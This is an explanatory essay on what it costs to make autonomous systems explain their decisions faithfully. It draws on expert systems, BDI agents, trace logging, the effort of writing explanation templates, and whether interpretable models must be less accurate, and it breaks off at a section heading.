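# Costs and benefits of faithful explanations for autonomous systems

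## What is a faithful explanation, and why ask for one by default?

An autonomous system, such as a delivery robot, a self-driving car or a software agent that books travel, is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The people who use such a system, build it or investigate its accidents therefore often want to know afterwards why it acted as it did. Researchers disagree about how large the drawbacks and benefits of giving them a true answer are, and about whether every such system should have to provide one.

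In an invented example, a delivery robot carrying a parcel along a hospital corridor stops at an open doorway for forty seconds. A nurse with a trolley, waiting behind it, asks why. The robot's camera software has labelled a coat on a hook at the edge of the door as a person, with a probability of 0.58, and anything above 0.5 is enough for that label. One of the robot's rules forbids it to enter a doorway with a person in it. There is a second route, but the robot's planner has rated the detour as slower than waiting.

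The robot could answer, "I detected a person in the doorway, and I don't enter an occupied doorway." It could answer, "I stopped to let you go first." Or it could display four hundred lines of time-stamped sensor readings, label probabilities and rule checks.

### Faithful, plausible, and merely complete

A faithful explanation states the factors and steps that actually produced a decision. The answer about the detected person is faithful because the mistaken label made the robot stop, even though there was no person in the doorway. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes faithfulness, which is accuracy about the model's decision-making process, from a sound argument for the correct answer. The faithful answer is useful here because a nurse who hears it can look round, see the coat and move it.

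The polite answer is a plausible explanation, meaning one that people find convincing, whether or not it is faithful. It is false, but the nurse has no reason to doubt it, and the coat stays where it is. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the attached explanation for the model's real reasoning. They also argue that people can't tell whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, since anyone who understood the model well enough to tell would not have needed the explanation, so a survey of user satisfaction measures only plausibility. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility in AI explanations as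 an ethical issue.

The four hundred lines are a trace, a time-ordered record of what a system perceived, inferred and did. They contain everything in the faithful answer, but the nurse still doesn't know why the robot stopped. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) gives a similar example. A car's navigation system leads the driver off the freeway and back on at the next junction because a traffic message has reported an accident on the stretch between. The message log contains the reason in a form that an engineer can use but an average driver can't, whereas an accident symbol on the map might make the reason clear to the driver immediately. Under the paper's definition, something counts as an explanation only relative to a target group. A typical member of that group has to come away understanding what was explained, not merely feeling that they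 do.

Turning a trace into a sentence requires choosing what to include, and those choices can be wrong. Winfield, Booth and colleagues (2021) report in *IEEE P7001* that this problem troubled the group that drafted a transparency standard for the engineering association IEEE. Some stakeholders can't use a log and need an explanation in context, but a machine-made summary is an interpretation and may introduce errors or biases that the log didn't have.

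The difficulty of the selection depends on what made the decision. The robot's doorway rule is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow from input to output. Its image labeller is presumably a neural network, which nobody can follow by reading its numbers. An engineer who wants to know why the coat looked like a person needs a post-hoc explanation, which a separate method produces after an opaque model has decided. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that one popular method, a text generator trained on explanations that people wrote, gives no guarantee of faithfulness. They add that anyone who calls a model "inherently interpretable" has to verify that claim like any other.

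They also think explanations will probably never be completely faithful, because an explanation approximates the process it describes and so loses information. They would rather ask whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given use. The robot's one-sentence answer, which leaves out the 0.58 and the slower detour, is faithful enough for moving a coat but not for the engineer who has to decide whether 0.5 is a sensible threshold.

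### Where the claim comes from

A default requirement is a rule that a system must explain itself unless its designer shows good reason why not. The best argument for it is roughly that a system acting on its own already consults goals and conditions when it makes a decision, so recording them and putting them into words adds little to the work of building the system. The explanations would then give users grounds for trust, engineers grounds for confidence, and courts and investigators evidence to work with. The roboticist Alan Winfield took this position to its limit in Robohub's *The infrastructure of life part 2* (2017), where he proposed that it should always be possible to find out why an autonomous system made a particular decision, a proposition he called radical. *In Terms of Explainability* (Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger, 2026) classes self-explanation as a crucial "non-functional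 requirement", which is software engineers' term for a quality that a system must have, as opposed to a task it performs.

The oldest premise is that explanations take little work to produce. It comes from expert systems, programs that answered specialist questions by applying hundreds of if-then rules. One of them, MYCIN, was a 1970s medical program that identified the bacteria behind an infection and advised on drugs. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues wrote that where the rules themselves show why the program acted, explaining "can simply entail printing each rule" or its English translation.

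A doctor using MYCIN could type WHY whenever the program asked a question. If the question was whether the patient caught the infection in hospital, for example, the program displayed its current goal (finding the organism's category), the facts it had already established (the organism was gram-negative, rod-shaped, and able to live with or without oxygen), and the rule it was trying to apply: if the infection did not come from the hospital, there is strong evidence, weighted 0.8, for a particular family of bacteria. Typing WHY again showed the higher-level goal that finding the category served. Typing HOW showed where an established fact came from, either another rule or the doctor's own earlier answer.

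These replies were more or less faithful by construction, since the program generated the text from the same rules it used for inference, but they still took work to produce. MYCIN's programmers composed all its rules from a library of 60 primitives, so that one English template per primitive would cover every rule. The program kept a "history tree" of each goal it had pursued, every rule it had tried and why any rule had failed. The programmers also wrote a separate routine for each type of question and built details of how the rule interpreter worked into each one.

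Langley, Meadows and colleagues (2017), in *Explainable Agency for Intelligent Autonomous Systems*, recall that some early expert systems "simply replayed their reasoning chains", which led other researchers to call for something more sophisticated. Moore and Paris (1991), in *Requirements for an expert system explanation facility*, describe what that might involve. Their first requirement is fidelity. The explainer must generate its text from the knowledge that solved the problem, not from sentences a programmer wrote in advance, because the program will change and nobody can ensure that the sentences still match. Their eight other requirements include answering follow-up questions, adjusting to what the user already knows, and learning new ways to explain. Fidelity was fairly easy to achieve in a rule-based program. Most of the other requirements are about making explanations understandable,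 which took more work.

Researchers brought this claim to autonomous systems through the idea of a "rational agent". *Michael Fisher on verifying autonomous systems* (Muehlhauser, 2014), an interview with a computer scientist who works on proving such systems correct, quotes a 2013 paper by Fisher and his co-authors. They observe that neural networks and genetic algorithms can act autonomously for reasons that are "often quite opaque", and they prefer an agent that has explicit reasons for its choices and can give them if necessary. Fisher adds that he wants to keep this reasoning part as small as possible because formal proof takes a lot of resources.

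The usual form of such an agent is the BDI agent, a program that decides using explicit beliefs, desires (goals) and intentions (adopted plans). According to *Explainable Goal-Driven Agents and Robots* (2020), it typically logs its mental states and actions, and on request an algorithm selects the relevant beliefs and goals from the log for the explanation. In *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents*, Winikoff (2026) argues that this suits human listeners because people explain their own choices by what they wanted, believed and preferred, and a BDI agent has counterparts of all three. He also constructs answers to contrastive questions, those of the form "why did you do this instead of that?" If the nurse asks why the robot waited instead of going round, the answer is that the robot rated waiting above the detour. The answer omits the parcel's destination because the parcel would get there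 either way.

### Transparency as a design requirement

In the subtitle of *What Does the Robot Think?*, Wortham, Theodorou and Bryson (2016) call transparency "a fundamental design requirement for intelligent systems". They argue that people understand others by building mental models of them, and do the same with robots without being asked. But this ability evolved among humans and other animals, and it may rest on assumptions that a machine doesn't meet. An observer with a wrong model of a robot is at best open to deception and at worst in danger. Wortham and colleagues conclude that the designer, who knows how the machine works, is responsible for making it transparent, above all in care homes and hospitals or where a misunderstanding could be dangerous. They distinguish this from proving that a robot behaves safely. A robot could pass every safety check while the people around it still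 badly misunderstand what it is doing.

They support the argument by demonstrating that the recording, at least, needs only modest hardware. Their small tracked robot runs on a low-cost hobbyist circuit board. Its planner, the program that selects its actions, uses very little memory and reports the execution and status of every element of the plan to a laptop over wifi in real time. A display can then light up each part of the plan as the robot activates it.

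This argument is limited in two ways. First, the robot already had a readable plan to report, because its designers drew the plan by hand as a hierarchy with six top-level drives, such as avoiding obstacles and protecting the motors. Second, Wortham and colleagues remark that a person's model of another agent need not be entirely accurate so long as it predicts behaviour. Taken at face value, that supports explanations that help people predict, and a simplified story might sometimes do that as well as a faithful account. Their case for making robots less mysterious seems strong, but it doesn't establish that each decision needs a faithful explanation, and they don't estimate what it would take to provide one for a system without a readable plan.

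In a companion paper, *Designing and implementing transparency for real time inspection of autonomous robots* (2017), Theodorou, Wortham and Bryson ask for a mechanism that is always available and reports a robot's goals, senses, behaviour and reliability. They end by admitting that their beliefs about it still need to be tested.

Four years later Winfield and colleagues wrote that transparency "does not come for free". They say designers have to build it in, which may be very difficult in systems that are based on neural networks or learn continually. The remark carries weight because Winfield had made the radical proposition of 2017, Theodorou and Wortham are among his co-authors, and their article presents a standard, with graded levels, that calls for more transparency than most systems then offered.

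### Five costs

"Not free" covers several bills, and different people pay them.

Winfield and colleagues are concerned with the work of building the explainer. This includes writing templates and question routines like those in MYCIN, meeting the nine requirements set out by Moore and Paris, and deciding what to build. That decision takes considerable effort because, as Leue and colleagues find, developers still have no universally applicable definition or guide to work from.

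Running a trace takes processor time, memory, storage and bandwidth. Theodorou and colleagues mention that a robot with a reactive plan (one that continually rechecks its priorities) may call plan elements thousands of times a minute. Each call could add a line to the trace.

Lost performance is the most disputed of the five. If the hospital required the whole robot to be interpretable, the makers would have to replace the image labeller with something simpler, which might miss real people in doorways. In another example, Theodorou and colleagues suggest that a companion robot for children may work better when its user thinks it is more than a machine, so being open about how it works would make it less useful. They leave that trade-off unresolved and advise developers to keep it in mind.

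Explanations also take the reader time and effort. Bohlender and Köhl note that processing an explanation uses cognitive resources, and that information theory sets a minimum length for it, because even a well-worded explanation must contain what the reader needs to understand. The nurse is busy pushing a trolley, and if the robot explained every stop, she would soon ignore its explanations, even when one mattered.

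The last drawback of explanations is that they can disclose sensitive information. Anyone who learns why the robot stopped also learns that a coat on a hook will stop it. Winfield and colleagues acknowledge that secrecy is often a first line of defence in security, and that an explanation from a talking toy might reveal personal details about the child who owns it. On security, Theodorou and colleagues reply that obscurity is poor protection and that a readable record helps to catch tampering as it happens. They concede the risk to privacy, because a robot that can account for its actions has to keep retrievable data about the people it met, which hackers, companies or governments may want.

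### Three benefits

Advocates of explanations mention users' trust more than any other benefit. Langley and colleagues say that autonomous agents must be able to explain their decisions before people will trust them. But more trust isn't always better. Theodorou and colleagues imagine an elderly patient who fears a care robot and misses her medicine, and then patients who keep relying on a robot after it has broken down. The goal is calibrated trust, which is high where a system is reliable and low where it is not. Trust also differs from reliance, which means acting on a system's output, since people may say that they trust a machine and then overrule it. Winfield and colleagues write that transparency "both builds and calibrates confidence", but calibrating confidence in a bad robot means lowering it. They list over-confidence among the problems they had not solved.

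Engineers' confidence is a more modest benefit and perhaps a more dependable one. In a survey of explanation in expert systems, Southwick says that the designer must be able to trace a program's deductions to find and correct the invalid ones. Neches, Swartout and Moore, in *Explainable (and Maintainable) Expert Systems*, attribute both poor explanations and difficult maintenance to developers' failure to record the reasoning behind their design. The robot can cite its doorway rule, but if nobody wrote down why the rule exists, neither the nurse nor the next engineer will know whether it is safe to relax it.

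Accountability is another reason, and Winfield and colleagues consider it impossible without adequate transparency. Theodorou and colleagues give the example of a military system that misidentifies a civilian building as a terrorist hideout and acts on the error. Besides finding someone to blame, people then have to redress the error where they can and make the next one less likely, and both require knowing what went wrong inside the machine.

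These benefits don't all depend on faithfulness to the same degree. A plausible but unfaithful story can win a user's trust, at least for a while, and may win it more easily than the truth would. The same story is useless to an engineer looking for a fault and harmful to an accident investigation. But engineers and investigators have the training and time to work from a trace, so they can do without much of what makes an explainer expensive to build. Requiring a faithful trace therefore costs much less than requiring a short, faithful and comprehensible answer for every user, and an argument for one requirement doesn't automatically support the other.

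The difficulty of giving a faithful explanation also depends on the kind of system. A BDI agent already stores its reasons as data, so the work lies in selecting and wording them. A neural network has no such list of reasons to select from, and Langley and colleagues blame the field's turn to statistical learning for making explanation harder. An agent that runs on a language model produces fluent reasons with almost no extra effort, but it is unclear whether they are the real ones. A car that has to brake within a fraction of a second may have explicit reasons but no time to put them into words until it has stopped.

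## What does an explanation cost when a system decides by explicit goals and rules?

A BDI agent already stores its reasons as data, so it should need less extra work than any other autonomous system to explain itself faithfully. If explanation takes a lot of extra work even for a BDI agent, it is very unlikely to be easy for systems whose reasons are harder to recover.

### How the agent decides

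Such an agent's program is mostly a collection of plans, each with a trigger, a condition and a list of steps. For entering a room, the hospital robot might have one plan to drive through when the doorway is empty and another to wait when it is occupied. The robot's beliefs determine which plan applies. A belief here is a stored statement that the program treats as true, such as "the doorway is occupied", and it can be wrong.

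In *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, Koeman, Dennis and colleagues describe the decision cycle of Gwendolen, a programming language for BDI agents. The agent picks one of its current intentions and finds the plans whose trigger matches and whose condition holds. It selects one and carries out its next step, which may be a movement, a change to the agent's beliefs or a new subgoal. Then it reads its sensors, adds beliefs about what it newly perceives, deletes beliefs about what it no longer perceives, and starts again. Subgoals trigger plans of their own, so a goal such as delivering a parcel breaks down through several levels into single movements.

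A goal-plan tree shows these levels as a diagram, with the agent's main goal at the top and its possible actions at the bottom. Some goals require the agent to complete every branch beneath them, sometimes in a fixed order, while others require only one of several branches, each of which may have a condition for taking it. Each action can have preconditions, which must be true before the agent can perform it, and effects, which are true afterwards.

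### Six reasons for fetching a card

In Winikoff's standard example, an agent's goal is to get coffee. It can get poor but free coffee from the kitchen if it has a staff card, either its own or a colleague's. It can get decent free coffee from Ann's office if Ann is in. It can also buy good, expensive coffee from a shop if it has money. Ann is out, the agent has money, and both cards are available. The agent fetches its own card, goes to the kitchen and gets the coffee. Somebody then asks, "Why did you get your own card?"

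The algorithm starts at that action and works up the tree, collecting three kinds of factor. Desires are the goals above the action. The algorithm skips any goal that merely offered a choice of branches, because "I want coffee" is less informative than "I want kitchen coffee". Beliefs include the conditions that made the action possible and the failed conditions that ruled out other branches. The algorithm leaves out any condition that an earlier step in the plan brought about, so an agent that went to the kitchen and poured coffee there won't cite being in the kitchen as a reason for pouring it. Preferences, which Winikoff calls "valuings", cover the branches that the agent could have taken but didn't.

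The algorithm needs both the tree and a record of the run to return these six factors. The tree contains the condition "Ann is in her office", but only the record can show that the condition was false at the time.

| Factor | Kind | Kept if the question adds "instead of a colleague's card"? |
|---|---|---|
| I wanted kitchen coffee | desire | no |
| I had my own card | belief | yes |
| A staff card was available | belief | no |
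| Ann was not in her office | belief | no |
| I preferred my own card to a colleague's | preference | yes |
| I preferred kitchen coffee to shop coffee | preference | no |

Adding "instead of a colleague's card" makes the question contrastive, so the algorithm removes factors that explain both choices equally well. The agent would have used either card to get kitchen coffee, so the algorithm removes the goal of kitchen coffee, Ann's absence and the price of the shop's coffee, leaving only what happened at the choice between the two cards. It also removes the preconditions of earlier actions, because it assumes that a person asking about this action found nothing odd in the earlier ones.

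The answer is shorter only if the questioner names the alternative. Otherwise, Winikoff's method includes every factor that matters for at least one of the actions the agent could have started at that point. Setting off for the shop is one of those actions, and under his definitions all six factors matter when comparing the card with the shop. In this example, a "why?" that names no alternative therefore gets the full-length answer.

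To measure how much contrastive questions shorten answers in general, Winikoff generated 1,000 random trees. Each had at least 20 nodes, up to five levels, and two to five branches under each goal, proportions he took from an existing 22-node tree. For every action, and every alternative the agent could have started on instead, he counted the factors in the full answer and in the contrastive one. Full answers ran to about 25 factors. When the full answer had more than ten, the median length of the contrastive answer stayed roughly constant.

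That result is useful for anyone who worries that bigger agents will give unreadable answers, but it comes from trees with arbitrary placeholder conditions. The reduction was smaller on two trees from a programming competition, one for an elevator controller and one for a logistics program. Winikoff calls those reductions substantial too, but his plots show contrastive answers that were still at least about half as long as the full ones. He also counted factors rather than measuring how well people understand an answer, and participants in his later survey did not consistently prefer the short form.

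### Explaining the run that happened

A goal-plan tree describes what an agent might do. The tree for a cleaning robot that checks squares one by one for litter may contain the action "pick up" once, though the robot performs it fifty times for slightly different reasons. *AgentSpeaX*, a 2026 framework by Winikoff, Daoui and colleagues, therefore attaches a time to every factor and draws the explanation from the plans the agent actually executed, with their details filled in.

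In their worked example, such a robot picks up litter at time 2, and the question is why. Their program's output includes eight factors, among them the belief that there was litter in the square at time 2, five nested goals, and the belief at time 1 that there was no litter, which is why the robot had moved on to the next square. All of this is faithful, but most people would have been content with "because there was litter there".

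The coffee answer, "I preferred my own card", is faithful only if the agent compared the two cards, and many BDI agents don't compare options. Jason, the language Winikoff and colleagues work with, tries plans in the order the programmer wrote them and takes the first one whose condition holds. Gwendolen does much the same by default. If such an agent stated a preference, the explanation would be plausible but false. Winikoff and colleagues therefore report a preference only where the system has recorded one, and otherwise cite the earlier plans in the list whose conditions failed. Only the programmer knows the reason for the order of the list, unless design notes record it.

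Their program leaves things out where information is missing. It ignores internal operations whose effects nobody has described, and it follows only simple chains of inference from one belief to another. They argue that such gaps can make an explanation vaguer or add extra factors to it, but can't make it untrue. This claim follows from how they wrote the rules, and they haven't yet tested it on a deployed system. In the case study, they translated the agent's run into the explainer's format by hand. They leave the evaluation of efficiency to future work.

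*Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, describes a method that looks for a much shorter answer in the same kind of log. The method finds the plan that produced the action and the plan that would have produced the alternative, and lists the conditions that only the alternative needed. It then searches backwards through the log for the event that made each condition false. In one test, a household robot orders beer online instead of taking one from the fridge, and the method returns the moment when the robot deleted its belief that there was beer in the fridge.

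Davies and Esfandiari's self-driving car example shows that the same method can return an explanation that is true but nearly useless. The car turns left at a junction where it usually turns right. Only the right turn required the car's chosen route to go right, so the method picks out the deletion of that choice as the explanation. A passenger would learn that the car didn't turn right because it had stopped planning to. The real reason, a report of heavy traffic, is one step further back in the log, and the method reaches it only if the log links events closely enough or the passenger asks again. They add that if both turns had been possible, the log would need to record why the car chose one, which not every system does.

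### Keeping the trace

All these methods need a trace, which the agent has to write while it runs. Koeman and colleagues warn that logs tend to be verbose and that producing them can slow a program considerably. Both problems get worse if the log must contain everything an explanation might need. In one of their examples, it takes seven entries to record that a rescue robot has adopted a single goal, to be holding a piece of rubble.

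An agent can avoid most of this effort by logging only changes. A program can then reconstruct the agent's beliefs at any moment from its starting beliefs and the additions and deletions since. According to Koeman and colleagues, an earlier study by Koeman, Hindriks and Jonker concluded that such a log avoids the significant slowdown of saving the agent's whole state at every step.

This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how much overhead explanation adds. The earlier study was about helping programmers find faults, and its recorder covered mainly changes in beliefs and goals. To answer a user's "why?", Koeman and colleagues also had to record which plans were applicable, which one the agent selected, and which of several interleaved intentions each step belonged to. They don't report how much time or storage the larger trace takes. They let the developer switch it off, which removes the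 overhead but leaves the system unable to explain itself.

A BDI trace probably still compares well with the alternatives, because it records decisions and skips most of the computation between them. Koeman and colleagues mention an older tool that answers "why" questions about ordinary Java programs by keeping in memory everything needed to replay a run. Programmers found faults substantially faster with it, but its makers said it didn't suit runs of more than a few minutes, so it wouldn't work for a delivery robot that runs all day.

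Answering a question also takes computing time, though only when somebody asks. Davies and Esfandiari calculate that their method's computing time depends mainly on the length of the log, since the program may have to search back to the beginning for each distinguishing condition. They tried the method on three small programs and report its answers but no timings. For a robot with a month of history, an index or a cut-off date would presumably shorten the search.

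### Two hours a sentence

An explanation algorithm outputs a list of symbols such as "V: getOthersCard<getOwnCard", which someone has to translate into English. For his survey, Winikoff generated the factors with software and wrote the sentences by hand. Koeman and colleagues use a dictionary that a developer writes for each application. In their prototype for a drone that inspects oil rigs, the dictionary turns "enactRoute(route2, t2)" into "enact route2 with target t2", which is only somewhat easier to read.

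Huynh, Tsakalakis and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology and Software Architecture to Support Explainability-by-Design*, estimated how long this kind of work takes. They wrote explanations for two simulated programs, one that accepts or rejects credit card applications and one that allocates school places. The work is similar to explaining a BDI agent, though neither program is one. Engineers decide what the program must log, write queries to pull out the relevant entries, and write sentence templates that software fills in for each decision. The team chose templates over a text-generating AI model because such models sometimes produce false statements, and a legally required explanation must not mislead.

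The school program needed 12 sentences, which took 3.2 working days, or two hours each. The credit-card program needed 34 sentences, which took 29.6 days, or six and a half hours each. The credit-card work took longer per sentence partly because the team was still building its shared software, so Huynh and colleagues consider the school figure more typical. They also call it an upper bound, since the engineers had only basic command-line tools.

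The two hours are closer to a lower bound than to an estimate for the whole job. They exclude the work of a legal expert, who had already determined which explanations each program had to give. They also exclude building the shared software, connecting it to a real system, and checking the results with the people who would read them. Three of the paper's authors did the engineering, so nobody had to learn the method from scratch. They estimated the hours afterwards from the dates of the first and last saved changes and the share of each person's time that went to the project.

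Even so, two hours per sentence is small for an organisation that makes many decisions, because the work doesn't grow with the number of decisions. Over a million parents apply for school places in the UK each year, and one set of templates can serve every family a local authority writes to. Huynh and colleagues also expect clearer letters to reduce phone calls from disappointed parents, which would recover some of the money. The maker of a specialised robot that answers twenty questions in its life has to write much the same templates for far fewer answers.

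In the case study, the engineers had to revise earlier work thirteen times, in some cases because a sentence needed a fact that the program had never logged. On paper they could fix this by editing a template, but in a finished robot it could mean changing the software that controls it. The two-hour figure therefore supports planning explanations from the start, and is probably a poor guide to how long it would take to add them later.

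### Below the deciding layer

One of the credit-card templates produces sentences such as "Your credit score was impacted by your salary and a late payment". The query behind it collects the credit records from which the program derived its decision. It can show that the late payment went into the calculation, but not how much it counted. If a learned model computes the score, the explanation is faithful about the records surrounding the model but doesn't describe the model itself.

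Designers of BDI agents that operate in the physical world deliberately build in the same boundary. In the 2013 paper that Muehlhauser quotes, Fisher and his co-authors describe a layered design in which an agent with explicit rules makes the high-level decisions and other software handles sensing and movement. Fisher thinks this design is becoming more common in the aerospace and car industries, though he says his evidence is anecdotal. Neural networks can handle vision in such a system, in which case the agent receives "person in doorway" as a belief and has no access to the reasons for it.

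Defenders of the design can reply that this doesn't matter much, because the top layer makes the important choices. Fisher and his co-authors say the separation is meant to put "the important/difficult choices into an identifiable entity". People want to know why a robot went into the room, and few care why its left wheel turned slightly faster than its right.

For some decisions this reply is convincing. The oil-rig drone chooses a path between the rig's legs based on wind speed, wind direction and a tolerance for risk. If an operator thinks the drone flew too close, the disagreement is probably about how much risk to accept, and the rules include that tolerance. The drone's developers told Koeman and colleagues that the explanations would be useful to the experts who operate such aircraft, although the operators had not yet tried them.

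Winikoff's *Towards Engineering Explainable Autonomous Systems* describes an imagined accident in which a self-driving car hits a pedestrian. An investigator asks the car why it didn't stop, and it answers that there was a car close behind and that it could not perform another manoeuvre. Further questions reveal that it gave priority to avoiding the cars around it because its image software had failed to recognise the pedestrian, who was carrying packages, as a human being. The car's planner ranks harm to pedestrians as the worst outcome, so it correctly applied a good rule to a false belief. The error that mattered was in the image software, which has no explicit reasons to report.

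The hospital robot's coat is a harmless example of the same failure. In both cases the top layer's explanation is still useful because it shows where to look next, but only if the questioner can follow the explanation from one component into another. Winikoff's paper is mostly about what this requires.

He proposes giving each component its own recorder and its own explainer, suited to how that component works. A single interface passes the user's questions to the right explainer and hides the internal structure. Answers contain references to other components, so if a rule was applied because of the image software's output, the user's next "why?" goes to that software's explainer. The imagined car has three components, so it would need three explainers, three recorders and the interface.

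Finding the right explainer can be hard. In the accident, the sensing component might detect an obstacle, rule out stopping because of the car behind, and pass the problem to the rules. The rules might rule out a lane change and pass it to the planner, which might select slowing down and hitting the obstacle as the least bad option. All three contributed to the decision not to stop. A question about something the car did not do is harder still, since either the recorders must have stored the alternatives or the explainers must be able to rerun the components to find them. Rerunning the image software on the stored picture would reduce the data to keep, but the explainer would no longer be cleanly separate from the system it explains. Winikoff presents these as research problems. He had not built the architecture, so there is no measure of the effort it requires to compare with the two hours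 per sentence.

The top layer can also lack information about some options. Fisher told Muehlhauser that in his group's approach the planning software sits in the lower modules, and the agent chooses between the plans it receives. If the nurse asks the hospital robot why it didn't take the service lift, and the planner never offered that route, the agent can truthfully say only that the lift was not among its options.

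The size of the deciding layer affects how much of a system's behaviour its explanations cover, and the aim of covering more conflicts with the aim of keeping the layer small enough to verify. Fisher believes that high-level rules stay fairly readable even in large numbers, but he wants few of them because formal proof does not scale as well. When Muehlhauser asked him to compare 100,000 rules with a network of 100,000 nodes, Fisher said he would hope to replace the nodes with 1,000 rules, or even 100. A layer of 100 rules is easier to prove correct and easier to read. But if designers reach 100 by moving decisions into the modules below, those decisions become opaque, and the system's explanations remain easy to produce partly because they cover less.

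The extreme case is a design Fisher mentions in passing, in which engineers add a "governor" to a robot to approve or block the actions proposed by the rest of its software. A governor with explicit rules could explain every refusal faithfully and with little effort, but for an action it allowed, it could explain only why its rules didn't block it. The reply that the important choices happen at the top depends on how often the mistakes of real systems begin in the rules rather than in the software beneath them, which neither Fisher nor Winikoff counts.

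## Does a system have to perform worse to be understandable?

A BDI agent can explain its choices with moderate effort, but the mistakes of the hospital robot and the imagined car both came from image software, which has no explicit reasons to report. Replacing such components with interpretable models would let people follow the whole decision. The usual objection is that the replacements would be less accurate. A system can also perform worse if it chooses a slower action because onlookers will understand it without an explanation.

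### Three rules against 130 factors

*Transparency in Safety-Critical Systems*, a 2013 post by Muehlhauser for the AI safety nonprofit MIRI, summarises the older view that many of AI's most powerful methods are also among its least transparent. It quotes Nusser (2009), who described neural networks as accurate but hard to interpret, and rules, decision trees and linear models (weighted sums of the inputs) as easy to interpret but usually limited in accuracy. Muehlhauser presented this as a common view with open questions, and he thought that safety-critical systems should put reliability before capability even if that meant losing some accuracy.

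The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin thinks that in many important cases a system doesn't have to perform worse to be understandable. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), she calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily conflict. Her claim is mainly about structured data, meaning tables whose columns already mean something, such as age, income or number of missed payments. On well-prepared data of this kind, she says, complex models often do no better than simple ones. She prefers interpretable models for decisions about bail, medical treatment and credit, partly because she thinks any separate explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere.

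Her best-known example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to estimate whether somebody will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS, which searches for the best short list of if-then rules, produced a model with three rules. The model predicts an arrest within two years if the person is a man aged 18 to 20, or is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. On data from Broward County in Florida, this model and COMPAS had similar rates of false positives and false negatives.

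This is good evidence that the courts didn't need a secret tool with 130 inputs. It is weaker evidence about the trade-off, because the three rules matched a complicated questionnaire that may not have been the strongest opaque model available. Rudin reports that experts designed COMPAS by hand and that it would probably be interpretable if its owner published it. But she also cites other studies in which standard machine learning and interpretable models predicted reoffending about equally well.

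Short models also have a practical advantage that a test on clean data doesn't measure. If clerks mistype 1% of entries, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will contain at least one mistake, compared with 3% of forms with three entries.

A 2018 competition run by the credit-scoring company FICO is a fairer test. The organisers told entrants to build an opaque model to predict who would default on credit, and then explain it. According to Rudin, interpretable models performed just as well, and her team won a prize with one.

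She also argues that interpretability can raise accuracy. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms came within 1% of each other on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading its models to find and correct errors in the data and false assumptions about where the data came from. In the end, the most accurate models were simple ones. This seems to describe good data analysis well, although a team could also use a readable model to clean its data and then train an opaque one on the result. The New York project shows that somebody should look at an interpretable model during development, but not that the finished system should be interpretable.

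Interpretable models can also take more work to find. CORELS looks for the model with the lowest value of

$$\text{share of training cases it gets wrong} + \lambda \times \text{number of rules}.$$

The designer chooses λ, the amount of training accuracy worth giving up to have one rule fewer. Suppose a three-rule list gets 35% of cases wrong and a twenty-rule list gets 32% wrong. With λ at 0.01, the short list scores 0.38 and the long one 0.52, so the short list is better because its score is lower. With λ at 0.001, they score 0.353 and 0.340, so the long list is better. Although the formula trades training accuracy for simplicity, Rudin claims that with meaningful data a designer can usually keep the model small and lose little or no accuracy on new cases. Such optimization problems are hard to solve in general, but CORELS took under a minute on the Florida data.

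### Why a simple model might be good enough

Accurate simple models turn up in fields as different as criminal justice and credit. The proposed explanation is that several models usually fit a dataset about equally well. The statistician Leo Breiman called this the Rashomon effect, after the film in which four people give different accounts of the same crimes.

Semenova, Rudin and Parr (2019), in *A Study in Rashomon Curves and Volumes*, define the Rashomon set as all the models in some family that do almost as well as the best one:

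$$\{f \in F : \hat{L}(f) \le \hat{L}(\hat{f}) + \theta\}$$

Here F is the family, such as all decision trees up to a certain depth. L̂(f) is the loss of model f on the training data, for example the share of cases it gets wrong. f̂ is the model with the lowest loss. The tolerance θ is how much extra loss a model can have and still count as doing "almost as well". The Rashomon ratio is the fraction of the family that falls inside the set.

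A small example shows why the size of the set matters. Suppose a family contains 100,000 models, the best gets 10% of cases wrong, and the tolerance is one percentage point, so any model with an error of 11% or less is in the set. Suppose also that 526 of the 100,000 are simple enough to read, and that they are scattered through the family at random. If 1,000 models are in the set, a ratio of 1%, then about five of the simple ones should be among them, and the chance that none is comes to about 0.5%. If only ten models are in the set, the chance of finding even one simple model there falls to about 5%. (The figure of 526 comes from Semenova and colleagues, who calculate that with a ratio of 1% this many simple models is enough for their guarantee to hold with 99% probability.)

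The weak point is the assumption of random scattering, which the paper calls artificial. Simple models resemble each other, so they could all be bad. The measured ratios are also far too small for the example to apply literally. The paper estimated the ratio on 38 tabular datasets by sampling decision trees up to seven levels deep, with a tolerance of five percentage points. The ratios it calls large were around 10⁻³⁷%, or one tree in 10³⁹. At that ratio, even with random scattering, finding a good one with confidence would take about 5 × 10³⁹ simple models.

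Their second argument doesn't need randomness. It assumes that every good complex model has a simple model close to it, and that a small change to a model changes its loss only slightly. The simple neighbours of good complex models will then be nearly as good, and a larger Rashomon set will contain more of them. This argument is more convincing, but it depends on whether the simple neighbours exist, and they admit that most of their conditions are hard to check on real data.

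In their experiments, five standard algorithms also performed within about five percentage points of each other on the datasets with large ratios. They therefore suggest running several standard algorithms first. If the results are similar, searching for an interpretable model is probably worth the effort. This advice is useful, but two of the five algorithms were fairly simple, so when all five perform similarly, the analyst already has a fairly simple model that does about as well as the others. A gap of five points may also be too large to ignore. In a hospital, it could mean five more wrong predictions for every hundred patients.

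*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) found, across 19 datasets, that good models make up a larger fraction of a simple family than of a complex one. Simple models probably do well partly because the data are noisy. Whether somebody is arrested again, for example, depends on many events that no database records, so a complicated model has little extra pattern to find. If this is right, the trade-off between performance and understandability should be mildest where outcomes are hardest to predict. A simple model's success at predicting reoffending would then be weak evidence that simple models will do well on tasks where the data contain nearly all the information needed.

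### Head to head on tables

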